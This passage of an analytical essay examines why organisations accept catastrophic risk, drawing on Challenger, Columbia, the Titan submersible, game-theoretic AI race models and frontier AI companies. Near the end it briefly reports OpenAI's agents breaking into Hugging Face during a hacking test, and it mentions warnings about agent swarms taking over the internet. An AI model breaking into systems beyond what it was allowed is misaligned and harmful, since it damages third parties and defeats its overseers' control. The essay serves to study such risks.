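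Other writers have blamed groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group valuing agreement so much that they stop examining their decisions. The teleconference showed some signs of it. Boisjoly fell silent, and nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed. But the participants belonged to a supplier and its customer, spoke from three sites and had argued for more than two hours. The engineers stopped because they had lost, which is better evidence of unequal power than of a desire for harmony. Groupthink also does little to explain the reviews of the previous four years, which involved changing groups of people. Bénabou's model, in which denial spreads among people who depend on each other, does not require a close-knit group, but it would require evidence that they privately avoided the bad news.

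### Columbia: the pattern returns

NASA redesigned the joint, replaced many managers and flew the shuttle safely 87 more times. During the launch of the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing the crew.

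NASA's design rules required that nothing break off the tank and hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles had always returned, managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and NASA flew two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before finishing its study of the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board thought the engineers had once again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

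The recurrence is good evidence against blaming Challenger on a few reckless managers, because replacing them should then have solved the problem. It also fits Vaughan's theory, but it does not independently confirm it, because Vaughan advised the board and helped write its report. Investigators who already have the idea of normalized deviance in mind are likely to notice examples of it.

Pressure could also have produced the same pattern twice. NASA had again promised more than its budget comfortably allowed, and its leaders had set a firm date in early 2004 for completing a stage of the International Space Station. Both accidents also involved the shuttle, an experimental design that kept behaving in unexpected ways, so anyone who kept flying it would have had to accept some anomalies. NASA accepted many that never caused an accident, and investigators had much less reason to study those.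 The shuttle made 135 flights and lost two vehicles, about 1 in 68, so part of the recurrence may reflect how dangerous it was.

The group that wrote the shuttle's flight software faced the same budgets and launch dates as the rest of the programme, but Feynman found that its standards had not drifted. Comparing it with the other groups helps separate the effects of pressure from those of how people organised their work. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and the group treated any error found at that stage as serious, even though it had harmed nobody. Software is easier to test on the ground than a booster, which must account for some of the difference, but pressure alone cannot explain why the standards for seals and turbine blades slipped while those for software held. Feynman reported that managers had recently proposed cutting back the software tests because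 the testers had found so few errors.

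## The Titan submersible: a founder who shared the risk

Stockton Rush, chief executive of the American company OceanGate, risked his own life in his submersible, the Titan, unlike the managers who approved the Challenger launch. He was piloting it on 18 June 2023 when its hull collapsed on the way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush, the Titanic expert Paul-Henri Nargeolet and three paying customers.

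The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) investigated the disaster through a Marine Board of Investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own findings in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

### A hull weaker than the calculations

Rush and Guillermo Söhnlein founded OceanGate in 2009 to build submersibles that could carry five people and work from any suitable ship. Söhnlein, who left in 2013, told the Coast Guard's hearing that opening the deep ocean to more people required cutting costs at least tenfold, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

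The Titanic lies about 3,840 metres down, where the pressure is nearly 380 times the air pressure at sea level. Submersibles for such depths usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, which spreads the pressure evenly, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* explains. Rush chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. This hull held more people than a sphere, and because it was lighter, more kinds of ship could launch the submersible.

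Engineers calculated that the cylinder would survive far below the Titanic. The NTSB lists what happened when OceanGate built it.

| Hull or model | Calculated failure depth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One-third scale model, 2016 | 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| First full-size hull, 2018–19 | 13,200 m | Reached 4,000 m, then cracked |
| First model of a new design, 2020 | 7,500 m | Imploded at 2,800 m |
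| Second model of the new design, 2020 | 7,500 m | OceanGate stopped the test at 2,500 m because the model was about to fail |
| Second full-size hull, 2021–23 | 7,500 m | Passed a test at 4,200 m, then imploded at 3,363 m two years later |

The calculations assumed a perfectly made cylinder. Both 2020 models had wrinkles in the carbon fibre, so OceanGate changed the process and built the last hull from five layers, each about an inch thick, with glue between them. It never tested a model made this way to the point of failure. The pressure test in 2021 showed that the new hull could reach the Titanic's depth, but not how many dives it would last. After the disaster, the NTSB examined offcuts from the hull and found gaps in the glue and wrinkles that someone had ground flat.

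### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

OceanGate originally planned to have a classification society check the Titan. Classification societies are non-governmental organisations that review a vessel's design, witness important tests and regularly inspect the finished vessel. Rush dropped the plan in 2018. According to his first director of engineering, he thought classification would take too long and he was short of money.

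In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, reported visible gaps and separated layers in pieces cut from the ends of the first hull. Rush recorded their meeting about the report, in which he acknowledged that Lochridge had serious concerns about the vessel's safety. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

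That March, members of a submarine committee at the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, wrote a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Dozens of people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but one of the signatories said Rush received it anyway and told him that classification was too expensive.

During test dives in the Bahamas in 2019, people on board heard cracking, and an employee later found a hairline crack in the hull. The director of engineering told Rush that the hull was no longer usable and refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. He lost his job soon afterwards. But OceanGate did cancel the expedition, and scrapped the hull after further tests.

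### A loud bang in July 2022

The second hull reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. On 15 July 2022, at the end of the eleventh of these dives, people inside the Titan and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. Staff told customers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck.

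The NTSB thinks the bang was probably the hull's layers separating. OceanGate had recorded the strain on the hull but plotted it against time, which made dives hard to compare. When the NTSB plotted the same data against depth, it found that the hull behaved differently near the surface on all three dives after the bang. An alarm that counted cracking noises stayed silent on those dives. OceanGate had set it using noises from earlier hulls and models made by other methods.

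The Titan then spent the winter outdoors in Newfoundland. In earlier years a ship had carried it on deck, but in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 miles across open sea. The NTSB suspects that freezing or rough towing damaged the hull further, but it cannot tell which. The Titan's last message, sent at 3,363 metres, was a routine report that it was dropping two weights.

### What Rush seems to have believed

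Moral hazard cannot fully explain the neglect of risk here, because Rush stood to bear the worst of the loss himself. He also had his own money in the company. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he had to make "significant" personal loans to it in 2022 and 2023.

In a passage of its report quoted by AOL, the Coast Guard blamed Rush's overconfidence, which it thought had affected staff, contractors and customers. The description fits, but nobody has produced a figure that Rush gave for the chance of losing the Titan. Calling him a narcissist or a thrill-seeker would add even less, because the evidence for such a label would mostly be the same decisions it was supposed to explain.

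Rush did not dismiss every warning. He gave up the first hull after a visible crack and then a pressure test, which influenced him in a way that Lochridge's report and the industry's letter had not. After the bang in 2022, he could not see any damage to the carbon fibre because a coating and an outer shell hid it.

OceanGate also expected a weakening hull to grow gradually noisier, leaving time to retire it. Anyone who believed this could be reassured if the sensors stayed quiet after a bang. As far as we can tell, Rush sincerely believed it, but he had little basis for it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had never tested whether the monitoring system would reliably give enough warning for the Titan to surface.

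Past success would have made the belief easier to hold, much as safe flights did for NASA's managers. By the time of the bang, the second hull had been to the wreck and back 11 times. Even if each dive had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of 11 safe returns would have been about 57%.

Rush also deceived people. Courthouse News reports the Coast Guard's finding that he obtained his seafaring credentials with a fraudulent letter, which misstated the Titan's size and his service on it. He may also have exaggerated real but limited arrangements with Boeing and NASA. The Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds ‘glaring disparities’ in safety protocols* goes too far in saying that the partnerships he claimed with them had never existed. GeekWire reported a former technician's testimony that OceanGate was breaking off its ties with Boeing in 2017,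 and the exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page include an agreement between NASA and OceanGate.

None of this deception shows that he doubted the hull. A founder who is mistakenly certain that his vessel is safe may see inspectors as an obstacle and feel entitled to mislead them about the paperwork.

### Money, rules and control

OceanGate was short of money for much of this time. An engineer named Brooks, who left five months before the disaster, testified that the company had asked him to work without pay. When he suggested postponing a trip because of bad weather, managers told him it had to go ahead because customers had paid, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The Coast Guard found that the need to make the Titan look fully operational to investors affected several decisions in 2023, and that the Titan spent the winter outdoors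 because of financial pressure.

However, OceanGate cancelled an expedition in 2019 even though it had booked customers, so their payments did not always determine whether an expedition went ahead. By 2023, after four more years of spending, the company may have been less able to cancel, or Rush may have found the evidence of damage less convincing.

The law left gaps that OceanGate could use. Since December 1993, US law has classed any submersible under 100 tons that carries at least one paying passenger as a small passenger vessel, which the Coast Guard must inspect. However, the Coast Guard's guidance still described an older rule that exempted submersibles with six passengers or fewer. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", gave them small jobs and described the Titan as experimental, a category that neither the Coast Guard nor any classification society recognises. It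 also did not register the Titan in any country. Canadian officials knew the Titan was sailing from St. John's but not that it was unregistered, and they never inspected it.

Other companies looked for exceptions too. A representative of the Marine Technology Society testified that makers of small submersibles had all defined their vessels as something other than tourist craft. But the nine other submersibles known to be able to reach 4,000 metres all met the standards of a classification society or a navy. This suggests Rush's choice was unusual, although the comparison is not quite fair because none of the nine carried paying passengers, so their operators had less reason to make room for more people at a lower cost.

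Rush's own record is a better comparison, because he accepted outside inspection for another submersible. OceanGate bought the Antipodes, an older vessel that already had a classification certificate, and kept the certificate current for as long as it owned the vessel. Those inspections were little burden to Rush, but he refused outside inspection of the Titan when it threatened to delay the project.

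Few people at OceanGate could overrule the founder. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that he controlled every part of the company's operations and engineering. The first director of engineering refused to approve the 2019 expedition. His successor came from engineering management, and the next director was a software engineer. By June 2023, the most senior remaining engineer was also a software specialist.

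Employees disagreed about how the company treated safety. Those on the final expedition said safety was a priority and named the small boats that carried staff to and from the Titan's launch platform as the biggest hazard. Several others, including Lochridge, said managers had ignored problems with the design. Both groups may have been sincere. If people who worried about the hull tended to resign or lose their jobs, those who remained would have been more concerned about other hazards.

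### Who could have stopped the dives?

A different chief executive probably would have grounded the Titan after the bang. Lochridge and the first director of engineering worked for the same struggling company and knew much of what Rush knew, and both objected and lost their jobs for it. But neither had to find the money to pay the staff. A new chief executive who grounded the submersible might have had to close OceanGate, and investors who had put money into a cheap route to the Titanic might have chosen someone more like Rush. Söhnlein, the other founder, was willing to join Rush on a test dive.

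A classification society would probably not have approved the second hull on the evidence OceanGate had. The last two models had failed well short of the Titanic's depth, and no recognised standard existed for carbon-fibre hulls, so the company would have had to prove the design's strength by testing it. However, a society can only withhold a certificate, and Rush had already decided to dive without one.

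Stopping Rush required someone with the power to keep the Titan in port. The OceanGate subsidiary that ran the expeditions was based in the Bahamas, which requires submersibles to have classification, but this did not help because OceanGate never registered the Titan there. The Canadian board now recommends requiring any submersible that works with a Canadian support ship to meet international guidelines. Rush would have found that rule much harder to avoid, because he needed a ship to reach the wreck.

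An independent board of directors could have dismissed Rush or insisted on an outside review of the strain data. It would have needed to hear from the engineers directly, since Rush had the most reason to play down their concerns. By 2022, dismissing him would have been harder because his loans were keeping the company open. A board that took over in 2018, when Lochridge made his report, would have had a better chance.

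### What his own dives can tell us

Rush piloted the Titan himself, so by the own-stake test he did not expect the hull to collapse. His dives are much weaker evidence of how small he thought the risk was. A pilot willing to accept a 10% chance of dying over ten dives for the sake of his company would keep diving even if he put the risk at about 1 in 100 per dive. A pilot who put it at 1 in a million would also keep diving, so we could not tell the two apart.

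OceanGate had a liability waiver for its customers to sign, but The Maritime Executive reports the Coast Guard's view that Rush tried to present the Titan as indestructible. Customers who believed him had not agreed to the danger they were in, so part of their loss was external harm, even though he shared the cabin with them.

Rush's two stakes also gave him opposing incentives. Diving endangered his life, but he would probably lose the money he had lent the company if the dives ended. A refusal to dive can also be hard to interpret. The first director of engineering would not dive in the submersible he had designed, but he said this was because he did not trust the crew who operated it.

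A person whose life is at stake has a strong reason to judge the danger correctly, but may still lack the knowledge to do so. By diving in the Titan himself, Rush showed that he was confident, or willing to take the risk, and a customer could easily have mistaken this for evidence that the hull was sound. The strain data from July 2022 were better evidence. An outside engineer who plotted them against depth could have seen, eleven months before the Titan was lost, that the hull had changed.

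## Development races: a model and a laboratory experiment

OceanGate had no direct competitor taking paying passengers to the Titanic, so Stockton Rush could have waited without losing them to a rival. In a development race, a firm that waits may lose everything to a less careful one, so it may take a risk even when it has judged that risk correctly and would rather avoid it.

### How accurate beliefs can end badly

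Suppose Ines's company and one competitor have each designed a new battery. Each must decide whether to finish the safety tests or race to launch without them. A serious fire in either battery would lead the government to ban both. The table gives the average result for Ines's company in millions of dollars.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines waits** | 0 | −60 |
| **Ines races** | 40 | −30 |

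If the competitor waits, Ines's company can race and take the whole market, earning $40 million instead of nothing. If the competitor races, her company loses $30 million by racing and $60 million by waiting, because a company that waits loses its customers and may still suffer the ban. Ines therefore does better to race whatever the competitor does. The competitor faces the same figures and races too, so each company loses $30 million when both would have lost nothing by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

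Both companies would gain from a rule that made them wait, even though neither has misjudged anything. The table doesn't include the neighbours' losses, so companies could also race to a result that suits them both but harms everyone else.

The outcome depends on the figures, however. Suppose the danger of a ban is high enough that racing alone would cost Ines $10 million, and the other figures stay the same. She now prefers to do whatever the competitor does. If *p* is the chance she gives to the competitor racing, her average loss in millions of dollars is 10 + 20*p* if she races and 60*p* if she waits, so she races when *p* is above 25%. Her choice now depends on her opinion of the competitor, which could be wrong. It could also be motivated reasoning, since a founder who wants to launch would find it convenient to believe that somebody else is about to.

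A similar dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that racing to build it is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing is seriously dangerous, may bring smaller gains than supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race.

### Trading safety for speed

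*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of a development race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its *s* is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

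A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and a win is worth *se* more than a loss. But the team also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to a race in which *µ* is 1.

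| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are chances of disaster, and they are lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

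Psychology can affect risk in the model because enmity depends partly on how the teams feel about each other. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, even though the rules of the race stay the same.

### Racing towards an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

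Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing anyway, the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. Being first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 on average. If a competitor reaches AGI first with the same risk, a firm's average payoff is −120. Each firm would therefore rather be first than second, although it would prefer that nobody reached AGI.

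*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe does not deter firms from racing, because the loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out. If the loss in the example were 3,000 instead of 300, being first would still be 60 better than being second. But the loss cancels out completely only if the firm's own entry does not add to the danger. Suppose a firm that was sure to win could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 35% by staying out. With a loss of 300, it would still race, since its expected payoff would be −60 if it raced and −105 if it stayed out. With a loss of 3,000, it would stay out, since the payoffs would be −1,140 and −1,050.

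These firms suffer the catastrophe in full and still race. Limited liability would add to the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to go slowly and spend more on safety. If competitors believe the commitment, they have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. In the first battery example, such a promise would achieve nothing, because the competitor's best choice is to race whatever Ines does. It can work in the AGI model because firms choose how fast to go, and a firm with slower competitors can spend more on safety. This also gives firms a selfish motive to ask for regulation, since under a rule that binds everyone, no firm has to choose between safety and keeping up.

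Limits on resources such as computing power can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources reduce the risk because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit would make AGI more dangerous. Above it, extra resources increase the risk and a limit helps. Dziuda suggests combining policies that reduce the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

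### Two competitors or many

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. Its model assumes that every firm ends up with a product and that stronger products win more of the market. Each firm chooses how far to restrain its technology, and the least restrained technology determines the chance of a catastrophe. In this model, two competitors can be more dangerous than ten, although a single developer would be more careful than competing firms.

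This happens because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded market. The benefit of taking a little more risk is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. This fraction falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Each firm's loss from a catastrophe falls much less, provided the firm cares far more about surviving than about winning.

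The two models give different results because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a fixed pool of resources is divided among the firms, while Polborn does not. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would therefore need to know what limits the firms' progress.

Polborn also finds that all firms end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the firm that most wants to win. A more cautious firm gains nothing by holding back, because it weakens its own product while the most reckless firm keeps the danger just as high. One founder who is unusually eager to win could therefore make a whole industry of moderate people reckless. Competition would explain the moderate firms' conduct, but the outcome would have been different if someone less eager to win had run that founder's firm.

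### When each firm would stop if the other did

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al., firms make one decision and keep to it, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out. Real firms can watch their competitors and respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose when to stop advancing their technology. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If the danger is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does, as in the first battery example. If the danger is high, each firm would stop if the other did, as in the second.

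If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends no later than the point where moving further ahead would add too little profit to justify the risk, even if the rival stood still. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen to two rational firms if each suspects, even wrongly, that the other would never stop, and with enough suspicion no other outcome is possible.

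More openness does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh find that somewhat faster news of whether a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues also warn about information, but in their model teams learn how capable a rival is. Inspectors who could confirm that a firm had paused, without revealing how advanced it was, would avoid some of the danger in both models.

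### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe moves

These models assume that people respond to the incentives of a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run a technology company.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player's company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payment. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

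A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Some Unsafe moves made sense even in that group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 points each. If one chose Unsafe once, he would win outright, at a 10% risk of a setback, and average about 99 points. But if both always chose Unsafe, they would average only about 7 points. The 10% group faced no such dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

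Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how often they chose it. But among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe moves after the first round was 56% in both groups. Risk attitude, measured by the gambles people picked in an earlier task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

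The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People therefore did respond to a large difference in risk, but only slightly.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers did not predict, so some may be coincidences. After playing Safe, players were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless regardless of each other's moves.

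The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead is estimated to raise those odds slightly.

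People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's choices, were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this link is only borderline significant in the fuller analyses. It could reflect individual differences, since some players may have been more competitive or more hopeful than others in ways that a choice between gambles does not measure.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competition shaped behaviour more than attitudes to risk did. Their experiment can't establish this, because they varied the risk but gave every participant a rival. A better test would have some people develop the technology alone, with the same prize for reaching a fixed target, and compare how often they and the people with rivals chose Unsafe.

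The screen displayed each player's accumulated risk in every round, so few players can have chosen Unsafe because they did not know the odds, though they could still have felt lucky. The setback destroyed only the earnings of the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment concerns the failure of a venture, not harm to others. Players might have taken either more or less care if their choices could have ruined a stranger.

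### Competition in hospitals and vehicle testing

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows in theory that competing firms may launch too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long in order to learn from a competitor's experience. Evidence from established industries is also mixed.

In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who could bargain over prices but knew little about death rates. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates among heart attack patients. Their waiting times, which buyers could see, improved.

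From 2006 the government let patients choose between hospitals, which by then received fixed prices for treatments. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less, so they had more reason to improve care. Both studies compare hospitals in different areas, which may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the effect of competition depends on what customers can see and what firms compete over.

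The effect of competition also depends on who suffers the harm. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The drivers wanted a pass, and the extra pollution mostly harmed other people.

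Patients have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous hospital, whereas drivers benefit from a lenient garage. Competition might therefore make Ines's battery safer for her customers if they could compare fire records before buying. It would do much less for the neighbours, who aren't buying a battery and so can't switch to a safer one. Customers also need time to learn which product is dangerous, and the winner of a race to launch may sell thousands of batteries before there are any fire records to compare.

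## Frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In the race models, firms know how likely a catastrophe is and race anyway. Several leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, talk as if they were in a similar position. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since built far more powerful systems.

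The warnings have also become more specific. In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) capable of taking over the whole internet (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October, it told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

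People who say this are aware of the danger, so ignorance can't fully explain what they do. But they could be wrong about other things, such as how much safer the technology will be if they build it themselves.

### How someone who fears AI can decide to build it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so how to build AI is an important question as well as whether to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he adds that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

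This argument can be sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out, and the company's research and example would cut that to 15%. The company should then enter, and its founders can warn everyone about the remaining 15% without hypocrisy. But a new competitor may also make the others hurry. If that adds 7 percentage points, the chance becomes 22%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out.

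A founder who sees the first effect clearly but underrates the second will enter with an accurate view of the technology and an inflated view of himself. The volunteers in the entry game overrated themselves in a similar way. Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to check such a judgement. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025) that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take the risks seriously enough. Their departure gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and nobody can observe how the race would have gone if they had stayed.

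Optimism about the benefits could lead to the same decision as underestimating the danger. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, more people will die if the cures are delayed, so some risk may be worth taking. But he will accept too much danger if he overestimates the benefits, even if his estimate of the danger is correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

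Even if every figure were right, the choice would impose external harm, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people who never agreed to the exchange.

### Scientists who think the danger overstated

Other experts deny that there is much danger of this kind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because of evolution. He also thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they are poor at understanding the physical world and at planning. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they learn to build it, much as they did with jet engines.

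The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason not to be alarmed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to find and correct problems.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists this unauthorised attack as one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other is that AI is getting better at developing AI, which could carry progress beyond human understanding and control. The agents did damage without needing a desire to dominate anyone, which makes LeCun's first argument less reassuring.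 But a break-in at one company is much less serious than human extinction, and it is little evidence of how fast AI will spread through hospitals or power stations.

Developers who share LeCun's view may have misjudged the risk, but they are not knowingly accepting a catastrophic one, so their decision to build AI is not puzzling. It is harder to explain why people like Amodei and Altman, who think the risk could be catastrophic, build it too. The most common explanation is competition.

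### A promise to pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

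The race models predict this for a company with a rival close behind. Anthropic similarly warned investors in its share prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

A pause would be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it had released nothing new for six months, customers might have kept using its older models, but they could also have switched to a rival or to freely downloadable models, which trail paid ones by only about four months on average.

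Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs each new model to sell.

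However, the same accounts show $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the coming year's commitments almost twice. In November the company raised about $79 billion more in its first public sale of shares. It could probably survive a pause of several months, but the commitments make it much harder to stop for several years.

Ordinary shareholders also cannot force Anthropic to race. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have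 no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board.

These arrangements remove one structural excuse for neglecting risk, because public investors cannot outvote the founders for slowing down, although the founders may still lose customers. Investors have other kinds of influence. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion and also supply Anthropic's computing power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), points out that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, so the people with the strongest formal power to slow the company down are mostly shareholders.

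### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the whole industry improve its models more slowly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

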